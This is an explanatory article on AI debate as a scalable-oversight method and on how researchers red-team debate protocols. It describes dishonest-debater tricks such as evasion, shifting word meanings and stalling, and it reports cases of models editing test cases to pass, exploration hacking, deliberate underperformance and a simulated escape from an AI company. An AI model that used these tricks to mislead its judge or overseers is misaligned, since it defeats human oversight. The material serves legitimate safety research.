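# How AI debate protocols are tested for failures once they appear to work

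## How AI debate works and why researchers try to break it

AI debate is a proposed way of training and supervising AI systems. Two AI systems defend different answers to the same question, and a judge who knows less than they do reads the exchange and picks the winner. The judge may be a person or a weaker AI model. Researchers at OpenAI proposed the method in 2018, and other groups have since tried it with people and with language models. A debate protocol is the set of rules for who speaks when, how much each side may say, what the judge sees and how the judge decides. A protocol can do well in its first trials and still let a skilled debater win with a wrong answer, so researchers try to find these flaws before AI systems learn to exploit them in training.

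### Rewarding answers that the supervisor cannot check

Developers train much of modern AI with reinforcement learning (RL). A system produces outputs, something scores them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The score often comes from a person, which works only as long as the person can tell good outputs from bad ones. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by how much a human can contribute. In the easiest tasks, such as picking up a block with a robotic gripper, a person demonstrates and the system imitates. Other tasks are too hard to demonstrate but easy to judge. For example, few people could make a robot do a backflip by controlling it themselves, but anyone can see whether it did one. In still harder tasks, the person can neither produce the answer nor assess it, because a flaw is too subtle or the explanation draws on knowledge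 the person lacks.

Rating an AI system's answers by appearance rewards lazy and wrong answers that look right. *Writeup*, an account by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues of OpenAI's debate research in the second half of 2019, compares this to paying a physicist for each answer according to how good it looks to a layperson. It also describes an AI agent in a three-dimensional simulator that learned the wrong behaviour because it looked right in the flat video clip the human evaluator was watching. Automatic checks have the same weakness. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes AI systems that, in slightly misconfigured software-engineering tasks, edit the test cases to always pass instead of solving the problem.

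Researchers call the search for a remedy scalable oversight. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) divides it into designing a training process that teaches a model to compute something its supervisor cannot, and checking afterwards that the model does compute it.

### The 2018 proposal

Irving and his colleagues proposed using AI to criticize answers as well as produce them. If a person might miss a flaw in an answer, another system can learn to point it out. That criticism may also be flawed, so it needs a critic too, and the exchange becomes a debate. The simplest version of the game has five steps.

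1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may coincide.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides who won.
5. One debater's win is the other's loss, and each maximises its own chance of winning.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a judge deciding where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. The judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the judge now favors Alice. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice has nothing to add, Bob wins. The judge was fairly sure at two earlier points but was missing something both times, so the debate continues until a debater sees no further statement that would change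 the judge's mind. Alice also cannot win by switching to Hawaii, because Bali has already beaten Alaska and a debater who abandons an answer loses.

This exchange left out relevant points, such as Bali's beaches and Alaska's mild summers. All the possible points and replies form a tree, and a debate follows only one path through it. That path can represent the whole tree because the debaters choose it. Alice attacked Bali where she thought it weakest, so if that attack failed, her other attacks would probably have failed too. Irving and colleagues compared this to Go, where an amateur who cannot evaluate a professional's moves can still watch two professionals play and count the score. The inference holds only if the debaters are strong and evenly matched, because a judge cannot tell a reply that Alice failed to think of from one that does not exist.

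Debate relies on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar's story has to be consistent with everything the opponent might point to, so the opponent needs to find only one place where it fails. Irving and his co-authors saw this in an informal game between people, in which two debaters could see a photo and the judge could not. One truthfully said that a small rectangle contained a cat's green eye. The other, who had to argue that the photo showed a dog, called it a blade of grass and then had to explain why there was no green above or below it. If the claim holds, the best strategy is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible. A result from complexity theory supports the claim for ideal debaters and a judge who never errs, but Irving and his co-authors said that whether it holds in practice is an empirical question, and that the answer could vary by setting.

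"AI safety via debate" tested the protocol on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small image classifier that saw only six pixels of each image. When those pixels were chosen at random, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. In the debate version, two programs took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one, and the honest program won 88.9% of the games. (The two figures are not directly comparable, because the judge chose among ten digits in the first case and between two in the second.) The liar had to name its false digit before the first move. When it could instead win with any wrong digit the judge picked, the honest program's share fell to 74.4%. With the same images and judge, this one rule change more than doubled the liar's success rate.

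### Why a flaw in the rules becomes a flaw in the model

AI debate was proposed as a way to train models. Two copies of one model debate each other repeatedly, much as Go programs improve by playing themselves, and the judge's verdict serves as the reward. After training, the developer can drop the debate and let the model stop after stating its answer, so users don't have to read a transcript. OpenAI's announcement, also titled *AI safety via debate* (2018), called the method a way to get a training signal for complex goals.

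Beth Barnes, who ran many of OpenAI's early experiments with human debaters, also argued in an interview with Filan (2021) that one transcript gives little reason to believe the winning answer, because the verdict counts as evidence only if the loser raised every criticism worth raising. The important question, in her view, is whether a model trained for a while to win debates ends up giving correct answers. People could not judge all the debates needed for training, so she expected developers to train a second model to imitate human verdicts and to update it as the debates improved.

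Debate does not reward honesty directly. As Irving and Askell (2019) stressed in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, the debaters learn only to win, so training favors honesty only as far as the judge's decisions do. If dodging a question or using a word in two senses wins more debates than honest argument does, the harm goes beyond individual bad verdicts. Over thousands of training debates, each such verdict makes the model more likely to use the trick again. Irving and Askell therefore expected debate to correct the errors of a strong judge and magnify those of a weak one. They offered this as an intuition and did not know whether people are strong enough judges for debate to correct their errors.

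Training can also go wrong when honesty is the best strategy in theory. Irving, Christiano and Amodei described a cycle in which both copies of the model learn to be honest, then lose the skill of exposing lies because they no longer meet any. One copy then goes back to lying and wins for a while. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) studied real training runs in which models learned from an AI judge's verdicts, and found that the main benefit of debate emerged only as training went on. Tests on models without debate training can miss benefits and failures that appear only during training.

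In training, no debater has to lie, and both may defend the same answer. Experimenters usually assign the roles instead. The honest debater must argue truthfully for the correct answer, while the dishonest debater defends a worse answer with any argument that may persuade the judge. If the judge sides with the dishonest debater, the result is called a dishonest win. Requiring someone to lie makes sense as a test because people may otherwise tell the truth out of habit, whereas a model trained to win has no such habit. If the honest debater beats every dishonest debater, honesty is the winning strategy and training should find it, so testers look for a dishonest debater who can win.

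### Consultancy, information asymmetry and human stand-ins

Most experiments report judge accuracy, the share of debates in which the judge picks the correct answer. This figure means little by itself because the judge might have done as well alone or after hearing one side. OpenAI's first plan, in 2019, had two baselines, which were the judges' accuracy before they read anything and their accuracy after reading a single explanation that argued for either the right or the wrong answer. Later work has mostly used a fuller version of the second baseline, which *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) calls consultancy. A single adviser argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time, and faces no opponent. In that study, judges were right in 84% of debates between people and in 74% of consultancies with a human adviser. With AI models as debaters and advisers,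 the figures were 78% and 80%, a difference too small to show which method worked better.

If judges do better with debate than with consultancy, the reason may be that they hear both sides or that they hear the sides answer each other. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen et al., 2024) separates these explanations with a double consultancy, in which the judge reads the cases for both answers but neither adviser has seen the other's case. Any further improvement from debate comes from rebuttal.

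An experiment also needs debaters who are more capable than the judge, on questions whose answers the experimenters know. In 2018 hardly any AI system was better than people at anything one could argue about, so Irving and colleagues instead gave the debaters information that the judge lacked. The six-pixel game uses this information asymmetry, as do many later experiments with text. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, for example, Kenton and colleagues (2024) let the debaters read a whole passage while the judge sees only the extracts they quote. Information asymmetry is a convenient but imperfect substitute for a gap in ability, because a judge can usually understand a missing page of a story once someone quotes it, but may not understand the decisive equation in a physics debate without knowing physics.

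For that reason, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, distinguished information asymmetry from capability asymmetry, in which the debaters are stronger models than the judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) uses capability asymmetry. Its debaters are copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, its judges are non-experts and mostly weaker models, and no text is hidden. The gap between debaters and judges therefore includes skill at persuasion, which a gap created by hiding a text does not.

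Debates in ordinary language were well beyond the AI systems of 2019, so Irving and Askell proposed that people play the debaters. This resembles the "Wizard of Oz" technique in human-computer interaction research, where a hidden person does the work of a machine, except that the substitution would be no secret. Social scientists could then study the doubtful part of the scheme, whether people judge well enough. But using human debaters introduced a new kind of error. People may lie badly, or give themselves away by hesitating, and then the honest debater wins for reasons that would not hold for an AI. Irving and Askell worried mainly about errors in this direction, which make a method look as if it works when it does not.

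The researchers' own trials show how easily a simple misunderstanding can make a protocol fail. In an informal debate on theoretical computer science, the layperson who sat in on the whole exchange misunderstood the question and believed the liar. The honest debater could not tell what the layperson was thinking and never corrected the mistake. In the next debate, the researchers let judges ask questions, and every judge identified the truthful side.

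### The loop of late 2019

Barnes, Christiano, Irving and their colleague Long Ouyang made a routine of this kind of repair. They had begun with loosely structured debates, in which the debaters alternated statements of up to 350 characters, and they meant to show the transcripts to many workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The workers hurried. The team then switched to able, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on a debate, and the debates still did not work reliably. Large samples would have put a number on a failure that everyone could already see. By the last quarter of 2019 the team had settled on a loop:

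1. Run debates and see whether they work.
2. If they work reliably, try harder to break them, with more debates, harder questions, internal and external red-teaming, or a bounty.
3. If they fail, identify the problem and make it precise, through practical examples, a theoretical description or both.
4. Design a new mechanism that addresses the problem and does not obviously create others.
5. Build the mechanism into the rules in a form that human debaters can use.

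Red-teaming means assigning people or, later, models to make a system fail in order to find its flaws. Internal red-teamers belong to the team that designed the protocol, and external ones come from outside it. The team worked mostly with internal debaters and judges at first because its protocols still had plenty of failures that were easy to find, and finding them with outsiders would have been slow. It also aimed for more than 90% correct verdicts instead of making statistical comparisons with a baseline, because the simple target was quicker to measure. The target matched the team's goal of giving honesty a systematic advantage, not a slight edge that shows up only in a large sample.

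The team tested and revised its debates on physics puzzles more than once. In free-text debates, the dishonest debater avoided refutation by not answering questions. When asked whether ice of uneven density would change the water level when it melted, one debater pretended not to understand and asked a new question instead. To prevent this, the team made the debates recursive. The debaters pick one disputed claim, the next round deals only with that claim, and the judge decides the whole debate on the final, narrow claim.

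In recursive debates, dishonest debaters could also exploit ambiguous terms. In a debate about an iceberg with an air bubble inside, the dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. The displacement increases only if "the iceberg" means the ice alone, while the water spills over only if it means the ice and air together. Whichever step the honest debater attacked, the dishonest one chose the meaning that made that step true, and the honest debater could not reliably show the judge within 250 characters that the meaning had changed.

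The team responded by adding cross-examination, which lets a debater question a copy of the opponent as it was when it made a statement, before it knew where the debate would go. If the copies answer consistently, the meaning is fixed and the honest debater can attack whichever step has become false. If they contradict one another, the honest debater quotes the contradiction to the judge. People can't be copied, so in human debates, whenever an answer surprised the opponent, the debaters went back to the earlier round, fixed the answer and continued from there. This depended on good faith. Barnes and colleagues were hopeful about cross-examination but thought a dishonest strategy might still defeat it, probably one that mixed evasion with inconsistency.

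The following sections cover the second step of the loop, trying to break a protocol that has begun to work, and discuss diagnosis and redesign where a successful break made them necessary. The 2019 list relied on people to break protocols. Now that AI models can argue in ordinary language, researchers can also look for dishonest wins by generating many arguments and keeping the most persuasive, or by training a model to win.

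## What counts as a failure, and what an unbroken protocol shows

In the 2019 loop, researchers try harder attacks once debates work reliably, so they need a way to tell when debates do. Some measure how often the judge is right, some compare debate with consultancy, and some measure how much better a debater does by being honest than by lying. The same debates can do well on one measure and badly on another.

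### Three measures of success

Barnes and colleagues wanted judges to reach the correct verdict more than 90% of the time, taking at most 10 minutes to read the debate and decide. The researchers also wanted experimenters and participants to come away feeling that dishonest answers are at a fundamental disadvantage, which is harder to measure.

Judges can reach OpenAI's 90% target on prior knowledge alone if the questions are ones they can already answer. The team therefore looked for questions that smart, attentive judges often get wrong and debaters reliably get right. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, GPT-5.2 as judge was right 84.9% of the time before it read the debates and 90.4% afterwards. That meets the target, although the debates added only 5.5 percentage points.

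Comparing debate with consultancy accounts for what the judge already knows, but consultancy is a weak baseline. Kenton and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that beating it shows little more than that hearing both sides is better than hearing one side that is wrong half the time. The result also depends on the judge's capability. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that debate improved on consultancy only when the judge model was above a certain level.

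Raw accuracy can also hide judges' greater tendency to agree when they hear from only one adviser. If the adviser is right 80% of the time, a judge who always agrees scores 80% without catching any mistakes. *When does debate help a weak judge?* therefore reports macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well the judge recognises correct answers and how well it recognises wrong ones.

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that judge accuracy is the wrong measure for alignment. Training responds to the difference between what a model earns by telling the truth and what it would earn by lying, so they measure that difference. The experimenter runs the protocol twice on the same question. In one run the AI argues for the true answer, in the other for the false one, and each time the judge states how likely the AI's answer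 is to be right. The agent score difference is

log(probability the judge gives the true answer when the AI argues for it) − log(probability the judge gives the false answer when the AI argues for that).

If the judge believes the truthful AI with probability 0.8 and the lying AI with probability 0.6, the difference is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29, so the model does better by being honest. If the difference were zero, the model would gain nothing by being honest. The two probabilities need not add up to 1, because they come from separate runs.

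Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues' main example against accuracy is an imaginary protocol called OpenTrust, in which the AI chooses its own answer and the judge always believes it. On a sample of grade-school maths problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the correct answer more than 90% of the time, so this judge would also be right more than 90% of the time. Their own measure, the agent score difference, is log 1 − log 1 = 0, because a lie would have earned just as much as the truth. The example counts against accuracy in protocols where the AI chooses its side. It does not apply to the OpenAI target as OpenAI's team used it, because one of the two debaters always defended a worse answer and the judge could not believe both. Sudhir and colleagues accept that their measure is equivalent to judge accuracy when identical debaters speak simultaneously, because the judge reads the same transcript whichever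 debater is scored.

Their measure matters more for the comparison with consultancy. They tested several protocols on 100 maths problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and stronger models, some with a calculator, as the advisers and debaters. On a version of the score that cannot exceed 2, debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42, and a judge that answered with no help scored 1.24. Consultancy scored between 0.28 and 0.37, so it rewarded honesty far less than using no protocol. A judge that read one argument and could not ask questions scored 1.23, so they suspected that the conversation with the adviser made the judge easier to manipulate. This was a small demonstration with one judge model, but it suggests that a protocol could beat consultancy and still be worse than letting the judge answer alone.

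Counting wins can reward dishonesty even when every verdict is reasonable. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, December 2020) considers a claim that is 98% likely to be true. The honest debater says 98% and the dishonest one says 99.99%. Whenever the claim turns out true, the higher figure looks like the better answer, so the exaggerator wins 98% of the debates. Barnes and Christiano replaced the win count with a scoring rule based on the logarithm of the probability each debater gave to the actual outcome. Under such a rule, the exaggerator gains about 0.02 relative to the honest debater each time the claim is true but loses about 5.3 each time it is false, and so ends up behind over 100 debates.

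The trial with human judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* shows how the measures can give different results. Non-experts were right 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% afterwards. The accuracy of judges who instead questioned a single adviser fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

- By the OpenAI target, debate failed by more than 30 points and did only slightly better than a coin toss.
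- Compared with consultancy it succeeded, though by how much depends on the sum. The final accuracies differ by 9 points and the changes by 19, because the debate group started lower.
- If a win earns 1 and a loss 0, the honest debater earned 0.58 on average and the dishonest one 0.42. Training on these verdicts would on average favour honesty.

Someone who needs a verdict to act on would reject this protocol, but someone who needs a training signal might keep it if the average doesn't worsen against better liars. All three measures are averages. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose measuring the worst case next, because a single piece of vulnerable code that the judge misses might let an AI copy itself out of its developer's control.

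### Why a dishonest debater wins

In August 2020, Barnes looked for outsiders to play the dishonest debater and test the claim that the debater who gives the better answer at the start should win if they understand why it is good and have practised the honest debater's strategy a bit. A dishonest win can therefore have several causes, for example the honest debater's lack of understanding or practice, and it counts as a failure of the protocol only if a flaw in the rules caused it.

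The rules are at fault when an honest debater who understands the question argues well before an attentive judge and still has no winning reply. In one version of recursive debate, a random draw decided which debater chose the claim for the next round. The dishonest debater could keep picking the same question whenever the draw allowed, so the debate might never reach a claim simple enough for the judge to decide. The same thing could happen between two AI debaters, so Barnes and Christiano changed the rules to require debaters to give up a small part of their score to choose the next claim.

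Human debaters had a similar way to stall, but it does not count against debate. A debater who was about to lose could keep claiming surprise at answers in cross-examination and asking to replay the debate from an earlier round. The team allowed replays only because nobody can copy a person, so this was a loophole in the experiment's rules. Barnes expected to find such loopholes first. She planned a pilot with a few opponents and asked them to be adversarial in the debates but cooperative in working out how to run them.

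Sometimes the honest debater plays badly. In notes on a debate about three icebergs, Barnes and Christiano wrote that the honest side would probably lose at one step because its debater had not thought hard enough about which Wikipedia quotations would be available. The debater would have had to go back and rebuild that part of the argument around all the forces on the iceberg. To reduce such losses, the team offered trained honest debaters $30 an hour and asked for at least five hours a week for two months or more.

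A wrong verdict can also come from a careless judge. After online workers gave poor verdicts, the team admitted only those who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong. The physics condition was meant to ensure that the debate problems would still be hard for them. If an attentive judge falls for the same trick every time, the protocol has failed, because its rules are supposed to work for that judge.

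A debate may fail because the question is flawed. While preparing dishonest arguments, the OpenAI team found that several puzzles were underspecified and that there was a reasonable case for the supposedly wrong answer. They then let debaters ask a "question-definer" about the wording. This person knew no more physics than the judge and saw neither the debate nor the answer. A puzzle about a slinky, a coiled spring toy, failed because neither the debaters nor the experimenters could find a convincing explanation for what the slinky does, although videos showed it beyond doubt. The honest debater therefore had no basis for an argument.

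Experimenters can misuse any of these excuses. They can blame almost any loss on the honest debater's lack of practice, and a team that always does so will never find a flaw in its rules. To test an excuse, they can correct the suspected cause and run the same question again against the same dishonest strategy. If the dishonest debater still beats a trained opponent before a screened judge on a clarified question, the rules are probably at fault.

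### One repeatable win against a thousand

Barnes and colleagues wrote that for honesty to be the best strategy in debate, the judge must prefer the honest debater more than half the time against every dishonest strategy. A single exception breaks this condition, but it has to be repeatable, since even the 90% target allows an occasional dishonest win. They counted finding a question and a dishonest strategy that reliably wins on it as a negative result for debate, though they would have preferred a precise account of why debate cannot work for a whole class of questions.

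A thousand honest wins show that the dishonest strategies used in those debates tend to lose, but they give little information about strategies nobody tried. In the iceberg debate, an honest debater could have won many times against opponents who never thought of shifting the meaning of "the iceberg". More debates against the same opponents would have measured the honest debater's win rate more precisely without revealing the trick. Training makes this problem worse, because the honest wins may all have come before the model found a lie that works.

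A refutation applies only to the rules and the kind of question that were tested. For example, adding cross-examination countered the trick with "the iceberg", at least in theory. But new rules also give the dishonest debater new options, so the honest debater's wins under the old rules are only weak evidence that the new ones work.

### The argument from failed attacks

Suppose that nobody has found a repeatable dishonest win. To conclude that the protocol is robust, one needs at least three premises:

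1. The attackers tried hard to win dishonestly.
2. They were as able as the AI systems that the protocol will oversee.
3. The questions and the judges were representative of those in actual use.

If all three hold, the trials would probably have found any winning dishonest strategy. Otherwise, they may have missed one.

To find testers who would try hard to break the protocol, Barnes asked for people who were very good at argument and deception and who believed that some dishonest strategy should win, which gave them a reason to keep looking for one. If they found nothing, the next step was to bring in more people or offer prizes for dishonest wins.

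It is less certain that AI debaters make a full effort. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues point out that their results, like those of earlier debate experiments, depend on the assumption that today's models can imitate a dishonest AI reasonably well when told to. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* describes this difficulty in the design of its own debates. Developers fine-tune models to be truthful, so two debaters with opposite assignments might drift towards the same position and express it in different words. The experiment therefore required each debater to keep to one coherent line of argument. A dishonest debater that half concedes the point is easy to beat, so beating it is weak evidence that the protocol works.

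Barnes and colleagues at OpenAI wrote that even if a protocol survived the hardest questions and most devious strategies people could devise, they might still be uncertain whether it would hold for superhuman debaters. Gaining that confidence seemed to them "a very hard problem". The honest debater would be superhuman too, so the outcome depends on whether extra skill helps the dishonest debater more than the honest one.

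Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues looked for a trend among existing models by comparing the agent score difference with a measure of how well each AI persuades the judge. In debate, more persuasive models gained more from being honest. This is mildly encouraging, but it rests on five versions of three models and one judge, and Sudhir and colleagues say it guarantees nothing about superhuman systems. The trend could also reverse at a skill level no current model has reached.

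OpenAI's questions were unrepresentative by design. The team wanted puzzles with one clear right answer that the experimenters understood well and that needed little formal mathematics. Its ideal was the easiest question on which debate should work but does not. Such questions are good for finding flaws, because a protocol that fails on an easy question is unlikely to do better on harder ones. But success on them is weak evidence that debate will work where people most need it, on questions whose answers nobody can check. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) raise the same worry about mathematics in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. Experimenters can compare human verdicts with the truth in mathematics, but good judgement there may not carry over to fields without known answers.

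The choice of judge can also change the result. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, GPT-5.2 became more accurate after reading the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, narrowly missing the usual threshold for statistical significance. Most of the other weaker models showed no gain comparable to that of human judges. A developer who wants an AI model to judge thousands of training debates therefore cannot rely on a successful trial with people.

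### What the safety case of 2025 assumes

To make a safety case, developers set out step by step, with evidence, why people can safely use a system in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues, all of them then at the UK AI Security Institute, sketched one for a slightly superhuman AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works in an offline datacentre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the datacentre. The main danger they analyse is sabotage, for example through faked results. The developers train the agent by debate, and the argument for its safety has four claims:

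1. Training has come close to an equilibrium of the debate game, a state in which neither debater could earn more by playing differently.
2. In that state the agent gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Further training during use keeps the error rate below a fixed limit.
4. An agent with that error rate cannot cause unacceptable harm, because sabotage would take more bad actions than it could get away with.

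This argument depends much less on outside attackers, because the model's own training searches for dishonest ways to win. The attacker is the system under oversight, so the two are equally capable. The argument still assumes that the attacker tries hard. A model might avoid trying a high-reward strategy to keep training from reinforcing it, which researchers call exploration hacking. For instance, a debater might hold back a good counterargument that it does not want people to know about.

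Buhl and colleagues require an exploration guarantee, which is evidence that the model is not passing up large rewards. They propose, as one check, freezing one debater, training its opponent further and seeing whether the frozen debater's reward falls much. If it doesn't, that is some evidence that the frozen debater was not holding back. They admit that nobody yet knows how to get a robust guarantee and call this a major gap.

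Experiments by Brown, Kirch and colleagues in 2026 suggest that the gap matters. They made small models underperform on health questions, then used reinforcement learning to undo it. Recovery was slower with weaker judges in one experiment and with longer debates in another. Even with a judge that never erred, training removed the behaviour only slowly. The models answered multiple-choice questions, which is very different from the work of the research agent in the safety case.

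More exploration helps only if the reward is right. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a model trained by an AI judge without debate kept earning more reward after its real accuracy had peaked and begun to fall. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) lists a trusted reward signal first among the things the safety case depends on. Buhl and colleagues expect judges' random errors to average out over training, but they expect systematic errors, such as a bias that many people share, to teach the model to exploit them. They thought good human input would be one of the hardest parts of the safety case to secure.

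The argument also needs a protocol in which obfuscated arguments do not win. An obfuscated argument is a long false argument with an error that neither debater can locate. Buhl and colleagues had in mind prover-estimator debate, in which one debater breaks a claim into smaller claims and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. This protocol requires stability, meaning that small changes in these probabilities must not change the final answer. On an unstable question it returns no answer, so instability makes it less useful but not unsafe. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, published in October 2026, gives a simpler protocol with stronger worst-case guarantees, but it handles exactly the same class of sufficiently stable problems. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou built the first complete version of prover-estimator debate with reinforcement learning and language models. They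 studied misaligned incentives that arose even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory.

Failed attacks play a small part in the safety case. Buhl and colleagues list the ways they know of that even a complete debate, with every argument and counterargument spelled out, could reach a false answer, then cite red-teaming as evidence that there are no others. One way is for a debater to define the same term differently in different parts of an argument, as in the iceberg debate. Cross-examination prevents this but prover-estimator debate does not, and they hoped a future protocol could combine the two. They judged that their argument as a whole was not yet strong.

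## Running more debates

In 2019, Barnes and colleagues listed ways to break a debate protocol that had begun to work, and the first was to run more debates. This is also the simplest way, because the rules, questions and participants can stay the same. More debates give a more precise estimate of how often the judge errs and are more likely to reveal rare failures. A few dozen debates may be enough for a useful estimate, but a rare failure can take thousands to appear.

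### How many debates a claim needs

OpenAI's target is more than 90% correct verdicts. If the judge's true accuracy were exactly 90%, the probability of n correct verdicts in a row would be 0.9ⁿ, which is 5.2% for 28 debates and 4.7% for 29. If the judge gets 29 out of 29 debates right, the experimenters can therefore claim accuracy above 90% at 95% confidence, because a judge with an accuracy of 90% or less would do this less than one time in twenty. If one verdict is wrong, they need 46 debates in all, and if two are wrong, they need 61.

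A good protocol will often fail this test. A judge who is right 95% of the time gets 29 debates in a row right in only 23% of trials, so one early mistake is weak evidence against the protocol. A mediocre protocol can also pass if the experimenters try often enough. If they test ten versions on 29 debates each, and the judge is right 90% of the time under every version, there is a 38% chance that at least one version gets a perfect score. In OpenAI's loop, experimenters revise and retest the protocol, so the version that passes needs a fresh set of debates before anyone relies on the result.

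Ruling out smaller failure rates takes more debates. If the dishonest debater wins none of n debates, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate, p, satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives roughly p = 3/n. With no dishonest wins, 300 debates put the failure rate below about 1%, and 3,000 put it below about 0.1%. At 10 minutes a debate, the most OpenAI wanted its judges to spend, judging 3,000 debates takes 500 hours.

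### Verdicts that are not independent

All these figures assume that each debate is an independent draw from the debates the protocol will have to handle. In practice, verdicts that share a question, a transcript or a debater tend to be right or wrong together. Suppose the 300 verdicts come from 30 transcripts that ten judges each read. If the ten judges of a transcript always agreed, the experimenters would really have 30 pieces of evidence, and a clean record would put the failure rate below about 10% instead of 1%. For partial agreement, statisticians often estimate the effective sample size as

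n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of verdicts per transcript and ρ is the correlation between them. With ten verdicts per transcript and a correlation of 0.5, 300 verdicts are worth about 55.

The experiments in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* produced more than 75,000 verdicts from AI judges but only 200 distinct debates, covering 100 pairs of opposing statements on 10 scientific and technological topics. The pairs within a topic were deliberately related, so that someone with a false general belief about supersonic aircraft, for example, would tend to accept the specific false claims too. This suited a study of prior beliefs, and the verdicts show in detail how the judge models behaved on these topics. But for predicting how often debate would fail on a new topic, the effective sample size is closer to 10 than to 75,000.

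AI players also repeat themselves. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had pairs of models play a simulation in which one model tried to escape from a fictional AI company and the other tried to stop it. Each pair played 50 games. The same model narrated every game, and in 12% of the transcripts the scientist the AI was trying to manipulate was a Dr. Anya Sharma. The escaping models also used roughly similar strategies, which Engels and colleagues thought might explain why the stronger ones did not win more often. Although this game is not a debate, a thousand debates between copies of one model could be repetitive in the same way.

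### Random lapses and findable tricks

Some failures happen at random, as when a judge misreads a sentence or mixes up the two debaters. These occur at a fairly steady rate, which running more debates is a good way to measure. Others happen only if the dishonest debater uses a particular argument. If debaters come up with that argument once in 1,000 attempts, and it always wins, the chance of seeing it in 300 debates is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 26%. In 3,000 debates the chance is about 95%. An experimenter who saw no failures in 300 debates could therefore correctly report a failure rate below 1% and still have missed the argument.

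A failure rate of one in 1,000 may be tolerable if the debaters never change. But even at that rate, the argument that fools the judge would appear about 100 times in 100,000 training debates, and the judge would reward it each time. The rate in a trial is therefore a poor guide to how often a trained debater will use that argument.

An average can also hide where the failures are. A 1% rate of dishonest wins may mean that the judge errs once in 100 debates on every question, or that the dishonest debater always wins on one question in 100. Experimenters can tell these cases apart by rerunning the lost question with the same dishonest argument. If the error was random, the honest debater will win all five of five reruns about 95% of the time, but if the argument always fools the judge, the honest debater will lose them all.

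In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated, for each query, the probability that it makes a model produce an unwanted output, such as help with dangerous chemistry. The largest of these probabilities grew predictably with the number of queries, so the researchers could forecast failures at up to 1,000 times the number tested. In debate, the corresponding quantity would be the probability of a dishonest win on each question. Such a forecast would cover more questions of the same kind put to the same debaters, but not debaters who had since trained against the judge.

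Sampling debates is also different from searching for failures. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) distinguishes research that estimates how often rare outcomes occur over a given range of inputs from automated red-teaming, which looks for the inputs that cause severe failures. Even if lies win fewer than 0.1% of ordinary debates, a search could quickly find one that wins.

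### Why OpenAI stopped counting verdicts

OpenAI's first design in 2019 would have compared crowdworkers' verdicts on free-text debates with two baselines, which would have required a lot of data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 60% to 70% at the usual 5% significance level, an experimenter needs about 356 independent verdicts in each group, or over 1,000 for the debates and both baselines. The experimenter has to collect most of them again after each change to the rules.

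Barnes and colleagues dropped the plan once debates had failed even with able, motivated judges, and they learned more from the transcripts than they would have from a table of percentages. Both debaters often repeated their most compelling point in slightly different forms, and the judge lost track of which objections the other side had answered. Dishonest debaters sometimes broke the problem down in the wrong way and then made claims that were each true but together led to the wrong answer. Once the judge had accepted that framework, an honest debater who could only attack it did worse than one who could build a case of their own. The team therefore looked for rules that have both debaters present their own argument, attack the other's, and move at the same time.

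The 90% target also made small samples more useful. A judge whose true accuracy is 65% has only about a 9% chance of getting at least nine out of ten debates right, so ten debates are usually enough to show that such a protocol is far from the target. The team could then spend its time on the debates that went wrong.

The rules for recursive debates did not yet specify which disputed objection the next round would address. To be conservative, the team let the dishonest debater choose instead of picking one at random. Suppose each of three rounds offers four objections, and only one sequence of choices lets the dishonest debater win. Random picks would produce that sequence once in 64 debates on average, whereas a dishonest debater who understands the argument can choose it in the first debate. The drawback of this approach is that the results depend on a few people's ability to think of good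 lies.

### Nine tasks and five million model calls

By 2024, language models could play both the debaters and the judge, which made large trials cheap. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran one of the largest, reported in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. They used 128 questions from each of nine tasks, at most 1,152 different questions in total. They made about 5 million model calls because they ran the same questions through many combinations of judge, protocol and setting.

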